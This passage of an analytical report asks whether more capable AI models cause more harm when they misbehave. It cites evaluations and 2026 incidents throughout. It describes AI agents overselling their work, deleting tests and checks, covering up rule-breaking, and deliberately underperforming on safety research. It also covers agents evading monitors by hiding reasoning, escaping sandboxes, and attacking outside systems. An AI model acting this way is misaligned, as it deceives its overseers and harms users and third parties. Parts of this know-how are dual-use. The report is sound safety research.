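Most of these fixes match the ones the maintainers accepted, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code would find nothing wrong with them. A programmer using the model would also usually be glad if it found a fix that someone else had already written. Jain accepts that broad access is a legitimate part of some tests and objects only when it changes what a score means. The harm falls on people who choose a model because of its score, so the audit is poor evidence that stronger models do more damage in ordinary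 work.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, as less vulnerable to this problem. But it also published the unflattering result for its own model, which makes the audit more credible.

### Overstated success in real coding sessions

The research lab Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff, to find out what models do in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) covers two kinds of misbehavior. In "overselling", an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. In "monitor evasion", it weakens testing or review without the user's permission. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 read each session. While the researchers were refining the judge's instructions,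 GPT-5.6 Sol challenged the cases the judge called severe.

| Behavior | Public sessions | Severe | Transluce's sessions | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken. The agent received sixteen empty replies, invented an answer for each, and saved these answers as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would follow. In another, an automatic check stopped an agent from writing code that it was supposed to delegate, so the agent deleted the file that triggered the check.

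Neither example required much skill. The user in the first noticed at once and asked where the answers had come from. Transluce designed the judge to flag only misbehavior it could prove from the transcript, so the study tends to pick up crude cases. The researchers found it much harder to catch agents that misled by omission, such as calling work ready without mentioning that a required review had never happened. Almost half of the severe cases involving monitor evasion came from a single user, whose instructions contained unusually explicit rules about review.

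Overselling was less common in newer and larger Claude models, falling from 54.5% of sessions with Sonnet 4.5 to 34.5% with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. Monitor evasion showed no similar decline, with rates of 6.0% for Opus 4.5, 16.0% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. Transluce warns that these comparisons are unreliable because people used the models for different tasks and some samples are tiny. The Opus 4.7 figures each come from fewer than 50 sessions.

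### Limits that may follow detectability

Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench tests, a model manages a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible, sometimes in competition with other models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and proposed price-fixing to its competitors. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to induce it.

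Andon Labs noticed that the model had refused some actions that seemed less harmful than those it took. It suggested that the model's limits might depend on how easily others could detect an action, not how much harm it would do. Soft deception and informal collusion are harder to prove than outright fraud. If Andon Labs is right, the misbehavior that remains in a capable model will be the kind people are least likely to catch, which is close to what competence amplification predicts about d.

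Some of the model's reasoning text fits the suggestion. Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". But Andon Labs itself calls the idea speculative, and a simpler explanation is that developers train models to avoid the misconduct developers can recognize. Fraud is easier to recognize than a hard bargain, so a model trained this way would avoid the more detectable misconduct even if it never considered whether anyone would catch it. Under both explanations, the remaining misbehavior would be hard to detect, but only a model that weighs its chances of being caught would behave worse whenever supervision weakened. Testers could distinguish the two by offering the model the same harmful action with and without an obvious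 auditor.

The evidence is also thin. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also proposed coordination more often per email. It often recognized that the business was a simulation, and once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

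Despite its misbehavior, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 when it competed with them. Results for other Claude models are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements and ignoring complaints that called for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This result fits competence amplification better than Fable 5's does, but the balance doesn't show how much of the money came from misbehavior.

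### Whether sophistication is rising

In September 2026, Rogero summarized much of this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Rogero concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often. If both conclusions are right, they fit competence amplification fairly closely.

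The statement about frequency is well supported. Rogero cites studies that disagree, including some that count against MIRI's concerns, and the rates in test suites are just as mixed. The statement about sophistication rests on a series of examples. The earliest are game-playing programs, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. Later examples are models that extracted hidden tests and, most recently, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

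The most elaborate cheats of 2026 were almost certainly beyond the models of 2023. But MIRI's examples show the most striking cheats, not typical ones, and MIRI has reason to choose striking ones. The examples also don't get steadily more sophisticated over time. Copying a published fix, the cheat Cursor found in June, is much simpler than decoding the BrowseComp answers, which Anthropic had reported in March.

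The tests changed along with the models. Evaluators now give agents internet access, many tools and tasks that take hours, which leaves more room for long, complicated cheats. Evaluators have also blocked simple cheats. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried others. Some of the growth in sophistication therefore reflects better defenses, because the cheats that still work will be the complicated ones. The skill is still real, since a weaker model would presumably have given up, but cheats can become more complex without a larger share of them succeeding.

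A fair comparison would give older and newer models the same tasks, tools and loopholes. Cursor came closest in its comparison of three Claude Opus models, where the newest relied on the loophole most. But copying a published fix is easy, and Opus 4.6 could surely have done it too, so the difference is better evidence that the newer models were more inclined to take the shortcut than that they were more skilful at it.

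## Developers' records from training and internal use

The system card for Mythos Preview is the fullest published record of how a model behaves in training and internal use. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, monitored coding sessions by its staff, and ran about 2,300 automated audits, in which another AI model tested Mythos Preview in simulated situations. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than earlier Claude models but that its rare failures tended to have worse consequences.

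### Failure rates and the harm that would cancel them

One of the tests gives an agent a half-finished job on a company's live systems, with little time and nobody to consult. The agent fails if it takes a destructive action that nobody authorized, or if it gives up without properly looking for a safe solution. Another AI model simulates the systems, so the agent can't damage real ones.

Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary that takes these figures from the card's chart. The summary mistakenly describes the 0.8% as destructive actions in one place. Anthropic reported destructive actions in 0.3% of Mythos Preview's runs and ineffective work in another 0.5%. The 31-fold fall from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview therefore covers both kinds of failure, and giving up too early usually does much less damage than deleting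 someone's data. The rate of destructive actions alone fell at most about 27-fold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and by that much only if every Opus 4.6 failure was destructive.

For another test, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Opus 4.6 was at a disadvantage in its own sessions, because Anthropic had selected them for that model's failures.

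Two more tests measured reward hacking. One used coding problems with no honest solution. The other asked models to do impossible tasks on a computer screen, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. A model that cheats might write the email itself and forward that instead of telling the user the email doesn't exist.

The last column below applies the break-even formula to these results. It gives the factor by which expected harm per attempt, s × (1 − d) × h, would have to rise to cancel the fall in the rate.

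| Test | Earlier model | Mythos Preview | Rise in harm needed to cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated live systems, all failures | Opus 4.5: 25.0% | 0.8% | 31-fold |
| Simulated live systems, all failures | Opus 4.6: 8.2% | 0.8% | 10-fold |
| Impossible screen tasks, with a warning against cheating | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | 3.8% | 8-fold |
| Resumed coding sessions from Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | About 15% | 3-fold |
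| Impossible coding problems, with a warning | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | 20.0% | 1.9-fold |
| Impossible coding problems, no warning | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | 37.5% | 1.2-fold |

If the share of attempts that succeed, the share that escape detection and the amount of work all stayed the same, harm per uncaught act would have to grow 31-fold to cancel the fall from Opus 4.5. A failure that used to waste an hour would have to waste nearly four working days. If both shares doubled, an eightfold increase would be enough.

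The fairer comparison is between Opus 4.6 and its direct successor, which showed a tenfold fall in the rate of destructive actions. Total harm would still return to its earlier level if people gave the new model three times as much work and each failure did slightly more than three times the damage. On the coding problems without a warning, a 20% rise in expected harm per attempt would cancel the improvement. The evidence that Mythos Preview is safer overall is therefore much stronger for destructive actions than for cheating on code.

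### Rarer failures with worse consequences

Anthropic wrote that reckless and destructive actions by Mythos Preview tended to have "more dramatic unwanted consequences" than those by less capable models. It supported this with incidents from internal use and testing but gave no figure for the harm per failure. It had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model.

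A researcher asked one early version of a model to stop a single evaluation that no longer produced useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it stopped all similar evaluations, including every other user's. If 40 were running, this did roughly 40 times the damage of mistakenly stopping one. Another early version posted internal code on a public website when a colleague had wanted it for internal use.

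In the best-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Breaking out of the secured computer took skill that a weaker model would probably lack. The model needed no such skill to stop everyone's evaluations or post code in public, and those mistakes did damage mainly because it had enough access to make them.

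The number of incidents rose even though the model was less reckless in tests. Anthropic attributed the increase to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behavior by early versions of the model. Use grew faster than the rate of incidents per use fell, although Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to calculate total harm.

The final version was presumably at least as capable as the earlier ones, so its milder record is evidence against a simple link between capability and severity. But staff began using the first version widely on February 24 and Anthropic published the card on April 7, so the final version had less than six weeks to cause a severe incident.

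The automated audits also provide evidence against growing severity. An AI judge scores each session from 1 to 10, so the average score reflects both how often a model misbehaves and how seriously. The average for reckless tool use fell from about 1.26 for Opus 4.6 to 1.09 for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4a*, and the average for failing to disclose bad behavior fell from about 1.59 to 1.19. If the remaining failures had become severe enough to outweigh the fall in frequency, these averages should have risen. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it had difficulty making the audits imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the severe incidents happened.

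### Shortcuts during training

During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around limits on its internet access and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. Because both figures are rounded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 33%.

This is a rare direct measurement of s outside a benchmark. It happens to match the weaker model's 20% success rate in the invented comparison, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview is unskilful, because getting around a network restriction is harder than deleting a test. Without an equivalent figure for Opus 4.6, the result can't show whether success rises with capability.

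Anthropic's review also flagged about 0.2% of episodes because the model gained access that its task did not allow. The model sometimes did this even when instructed not to. Opus 4.6, a weaker model than the one under review, summarized the transcripts and rated how concerning they were. If it missed the subtler shortcuts, all of these rates are too low.

Some of the misbehavior was crude. In one episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its changes broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. The weak model in the refund example did much the same. In another episode, Mythos Preview used a method it had been told not to use and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The line might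 fool an automatic check, but not a person who read the code.

### Cover-ups

In a few cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. One version was not supposed to read certain records because they contained the answer to its task. It saw the answer by accident, when a search returned more than expected, and submitted it without telling anyone. It also reported a wider margin of error than it needed, so that its answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Another version changed files that it had no permission to edit and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history.

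Some earlier versions, when staff asked them to look for security faults in a piece of software, occasionally planted faults and reported them as if they had been there all along. This happened only in isolated copies of the software. A reviewer who checked such a report would find a real fault at the reported location, so an ordinary check would seem to confirm the report.

Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version of the model. Finding none is weak evidence when the rate is this low. Anthropic would need about three million transcripts from the final version without a case to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence.

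There is also some evidence that the final version tried to avoid suspicion. An AI model screened 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher examined the 20 it flagged, all from the final version. In one, Mythos Preview had to predict values from a set of data. It found the correct answers and used them to build several unfairly accurate predictions. It decided that a near-perfect result "would look suspicious" and submitted a less accurate one. Anthropic had not seen this pattern in similar tests of earlier Claude models, but suggested that those models may have found fewer opportunities to cheat. If so, greater capability could raise both the rate of cheating and the need to hide it.

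In four of the same 20 transcripts, the model found a way to cheat but decided against it on ethical grounds, in some cases accepting a score of zero. In two others it considered whether cheating was ethical and cheated anyway, and in another two it rigged the scoring software to award perfect marks.

Anthropic's remark that competence made misbehavior "harder to spot" comes from a 24-hour review of an early version of the model, done before staff could use it widely. The reviewers found that the model claimed to have completed steps it hadn't, made up missing data, and knowingly submitted wrong proofs for difficult mathematical problems. Anthropic didn't say how much harder the misbehavior was to spot. The reviewers missed the most concerning behavior, which emerged only in later use. Anthropic thought the short deadline had encouraged them to look for blatant failures, and that they would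 have needed many more transcripts to find rare ones.

### Tests of covert misbehavior

Outside testers found the clearest sign that Mythos Preview hid misbehavior better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They gave models sessions in which an AI had apparently begun to undermine safety research, and let the models continue. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output conflicted with its reasoning text in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

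Multiplying these rates gives covert sabotage in roughly 5% to 8% of all cases for Mythos Preview and 0.15% for Opus 4.6, a difference of 30 to 50 times. Mythos Preview's higher rate of sabotage accounts for a factor of only two to four, and its higher rate of mismatch between reasoning and output accounts for the remaining factor of 13. This is close to what competence amplification predicts, because a person who saw only the output would have been much less likely to notice the sabotage.

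The result has serious limits. The testers wrote the start of the sabotage themselves, and Mythos Preview never undermined research when they didn't. They warned that the test did not directly measure behavior in ordinary use. The 5% for Opus 4.6 must also rest on very few cases, since that model rarely continued the sabotage. A mismatch between reasoning and output also helps a monitor that reads both detect the sabotage.

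Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is instructed to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without alerting an AI monitor. Mythos Preview completed the hidden task unnoticed in about 4% to 5% of runs, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 had more time to reason, it almost always mentioned the hidden task in its reasoning text, where the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview mostly kept its reasoning to the ordinary task. A training error had influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent Claude models wrote their reasoning text, so its higher success rate may not come from capability alone.

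Other tests showed no such advantage. The two models did about equally well on a different set of hidden tasks, closer to real software work. Opus 4.6 was better at keeping a password secret under repeated questioning, and at one version of a test that told models to take an action only once in a hundred tries. That skill could help a model misbehave too rarely to be caught in testing. Anthropic concluded that the two models' covert abilities were roughly similar.

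Anthropic's monitoring of internal use provides further evidence against amplification. The company found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses. These were never subtle and often failed. In a handful of cases, an early version tried to persuade an AI judge to accept its work, using a method that Anthropic thought would fool very few models. But monitoring is more likely to find obvious attempts than subtle ones, so Mythos Preview may also have made subtler attempts that Anthropic missed.

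Anthropic also found that a more capable model can improve detection. As the investigator in the automated audits, Mythos Preview drew out concerning behavior far more effectively than earlier models, and it showed no sign of favoring itself when it judged its own sessions.

### Recognizing a bad action and refraining from it

Anthropic attributed the lower rates partly to changes in training and partly to the stronger model's "increased capacity for discernment". It also found that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but not as well as the company's recent Opus and Mythos models, which are more capable.

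An experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview suggests how better judgment might work. Anthropic resumed coding sessions just before a destructive action. The model was less likely to go ahead if it reasoned first, apparently because reasoning drew attention to the risks. When researchers artificially strengthened internal patterns associated with calm, the model reasoned less and did more damage. Strengthening patterns associated with caution or frustration had the opposite effect.

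But models can also recognize a bad action and take it anyway. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during misbehavior and regularly found patterns associated with rule-breaking, security risks and concealment, even when the reasoning text mentioned none of these. The method that translates this activity into words can invent details, so no single reading is reliable. Still, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. If these readings are right, models misbehave only partly because they don't understand what people want, and improving their understanding won't be enough to stop the rest of the misbehavior.

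A model's goals also affect how it misbehaves. Andon Labs put an early version of Mythos Preview in a simulated vending business, with instructions that only the most profitable agent would survive. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. This plan required a good understanding of the competitor's position. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 did anything like this.

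### Later Claude models

Mythos 5 was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview but behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found that, in internal use, Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. It sometimes interpreted instructions too permissively and fabricated information that could matter for security. In one incident, several copies of the model shared computing resources while working on mathematical problems, and they used aggressive tactics against each other to finish their own problems.

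Other cases involved ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. In another session, it described its code as "verified by tonight's run" although the code had changed since that run. The user had to press it to run the final version. A false claim like this is easy to make and believe but also easy to check, so its success depends more on whether the user checks it than on the model's skill.

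Mythos 5 is more capable than Mythos Preview, but in this one comparison it was no better at hiding. It did worse on both sets of hidden tasks, including SHADE-Arena. Even when Anthropic trained it on successful attempts or searched for instructions that would help it, it only approached the results that Mythos Preview got without such help. However, its reasoning text was denser and contained more jargon, which makes oversight harder even when a model isn't hiding anything.

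Anthropic's risk ratings are a poor measure of these changes. The Mythos 5 card rated alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed assessment. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, which also had the strongest overall cybersecurity skills of any model the company had released. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the public version of Mythos 5.1 as the most capable publicly available model at the time by "a healthy margin".

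But a rating like this combines a model's behavior, its abilities, the safeguards around it and the developer's confidence in its own evidence. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it became less confident in its earlier evidence as its models became more capable, so the change doesn't confirm competence amplification.

### Test awareness

All of these measurements could understate misbehavior if models behave better when they recognize a test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of audits, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model considered that it might be in a test, usually without saying so. Anthropic found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 responses from real coding sessions by staff.

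Test awareness seems to have increased since then. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test more often than earlier models, and reasoned more about how a grader would score its work. Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic reported test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The company has changed its scenarios and methods between models, so the rise from 29% to 43% is only a rough measure of the increase.

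If a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, test awareness in 43% of transcripts would mean that its true misbehavior rate is about 1.75 times the measured one (1 ÷ 0.57). Awareness in 29% would mean that it is 1.4 times the measured rate. Correcting for this would erase the small improvement on coding problems but preserve most of a tenfold drop in misbehavior.

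The calculation assumes that models recognize all kinds of test equally often, but Mythos Preview was particularly likely to recognize a test when the scenario threatened it with shutdown, gave it great autonomy when the stakes were high, or let it discover wrongdoing. Misbehavior would also do the most harm in those scenarios. A model could look safe in all of them because it recognized them as tests, while the audit's overall average barely changed.

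Anthropic tested whether awareness of being tested explained the good behavior of an early version of Mythos Preview by weakening the internal patterns linked to that awareness. Misbehavior rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and the overall rate of misbehavior stayed below that of an unaltered Opus 4.6. Test awareness therefore explains some of the model's good behavior but probably not all of its improvement. Some awareness may have remained, because the researchers could weaken these patterns only so far before the model's output became abnormal.

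### GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance

OpenAI reported a different kind of concealment in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when the description was research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

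OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A copied answer or a deleted test leaves evidence in the transcript, but a poor result may just mean that the task was hard. OpenAI measured the difference by comparing results on matched tasks, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. Any single act was therefore very unlikely to be detected. The harm could also be considerable, because researchers might abandon a useful safety method after the model made it look unworkable.

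The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol fits competence amplification well. That older model cheated so often and so openly that METR could not measure its abilities, while the newer one produced weak work that passed for an honest failure. A low cheating rate would not rule out such behavior. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, but those tests looked for things like tampering with scores, not deliberately poor effort.

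Better judgment may also have contributed. OpenAI found that the drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, could reasonably raise such doubts, and OpenAI wrote that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. On this reading, the model was right to object but should have done so openly, so that the researchers could explain their purpose or use another model. Its hidden underperformance instead gave them false information.

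Mythos Preview showed similar reluctance but was more open about it. Anthropic reports that in one test the model refused 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 12% for Opus 4.6. Most of these were partial refusals, in which it said what it would not do and offered to do the rest. A highly capable model can therefore object openly, so something other than capability must explain why GPT-6 Astra did not. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause.

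Training may have taught the model to avoid refusals without removing the doubts behind them. OpenAI could test this by telling the model that it may decline any task. In *ImpossibleBench*, a similar option to stop and ask for a person greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. If the gap between the two kinds of research disappeared, the model had probably lacked an acceptable way to object. If it remained, the concealment would be harder to explain as good judgment under pressure.

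### What developers can leave out or miss

Developers' records are good evidence that a kind of misbehavior exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published findings that reflect badly on their own products, and such findings deserve more trust than favorable ones. The records are much weaker evidence that a kind of misbehavior is rare, because they include only what the developer looked for, found and decided to publish.

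These records are even weaker as evidence of a trend. Anthropic first used its method for detecting unspoken test awareness on Mythos Preview and did not apply it to earlier models, so nobody knows whether the 29% figure was an increase. It also made some tests harder because older models had nearly perfect scores, so the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Many of its most striking findings concern early versions of a model that no outsider can now examine.

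Outside reviewers can check how well a developer documents its work, but not the records themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compared the system card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not evaluate the models.

A developer can also be wrong about its own model. Anthropic identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview, and wrote that this standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models. It had also underestimated the risk from early versions when it first gave them to staff. Neither the automated audits nor the 24-hour review had revealed how severe the problem was. Anthropic learned this when people used the model for real work and noticed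 the damage it did.

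## The incidents of 2026 and what the models knew about the harm

In 2026, some AI agents attacked uninvolved people and companies during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models. In each test, an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded.

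These cases support competence amplification only if a weaker model with the same inclination could not have done as much damage. The better-judgment view predicts that understanding the harm would stop a model. Investigators had the transcripts, so they could examine whether the models understood the harm and whether that understanding stopped them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to get the flag using only that flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so the task was impossible for many agents.

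OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from one internal store, and some found that they could leave messages for each other there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

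The agents apparently wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked. But OpenAI's set-up didn't check the transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

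One agent found working Hugging Face passwords that someone had exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and agents that had been working on other ways to cheat switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. By the following morning, they had reached private databases and code.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity and that Hugging Face's own team detected and stopped the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before it knew which model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI had already had a warning on July 4, when agents overloaded the shared software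 store and caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, erased the messages agents had left in the store, and restarted on July 7, but a new message board appeared the next day.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. It also wrote there that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

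A weaker model could probably have joined this attack but not led it. A few agents made the breakthroughs and posted them, and hundreds of others then copied the method or took on small assignments. METR judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest. The harm came from cooperation as well as individual skill, and the five-term formula leaves out cooperation because it treats each act separately.

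To test inclination separately from capability, Anthropic simulated the attack so that it needed little skill. None of eight released Claude models, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. So when the attack is easy, inclination matters more than capability. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 could have carried out the real attack.

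The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents' reasoning text suggests they wanted to fool the scoring system, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification.

METR's investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so the findings may be too charitable. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

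### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all related tests within about an hour. The agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent harmful files to other people. One recipient suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting harm.

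AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions, because a single agent took most of the 17 actions in one sustained effort. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. But the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore have made others more likely.

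The conditions contributed a good deal to the behavior. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

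The most serious attempt required little unusual skill. A weaker model or a person could also write friendly comments under several names. Mythos 5 stood out for how long it kept going and how many approaches it tried, but its attempt failed because a person reviewed the code and rejected it. In the formula's terms, the attempt was ambitious, but there is no sign of a higher success rate or a lower detection rate. AISI nevertheless warned that several cases had come close to causing harm, which only people's vigilance had prevented.

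### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models reached the internet by accident. An outside company had built the tests, whose instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them anyway. Anthropic assessed four incidents in September 2026:

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organization's system, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Used up its budget |
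| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Lost access |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target shut down | Recognized a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside computers installed, then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |

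Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. It didn't find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as severe.

Two of the weaker models did some of this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, in each of the first three cases that Anthropic disclosed. The early Opus 4.6 got further into its victim's system with a password it found in a file.

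The damage didn't grow with capability either. Opus 4.7 took real people's data and deleted at least one account. Mythos 5's package could have done much more damage, but it was online for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 computers belonged to security companies that were checking new software in isolation.

Mythos 5 did need perseverance. It succeeded in publishing the package more than 1,300 actions after deciding to do so. Along the way it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number to register with and cryptocurrency to pay for one. A weaker model might have given up sooner, but perseverance alone doesn't distinguish Mythos 5 from Opus 4.7, which had worked on its practice target for about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company.

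The best evidence for competence amplification in these cases comes from detection. Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its AI monitors, which reviews completed sessions. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's too.

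Here a more capable model's misbehavior was much harder to catch because of what the model wrote, but only for one kind of monitor. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. A different classifier, which judges each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic's newest monitors, which it built after the incidents to stop models leaving their test environments, reliably caught all of this behavior.

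### Obstacles and scruples

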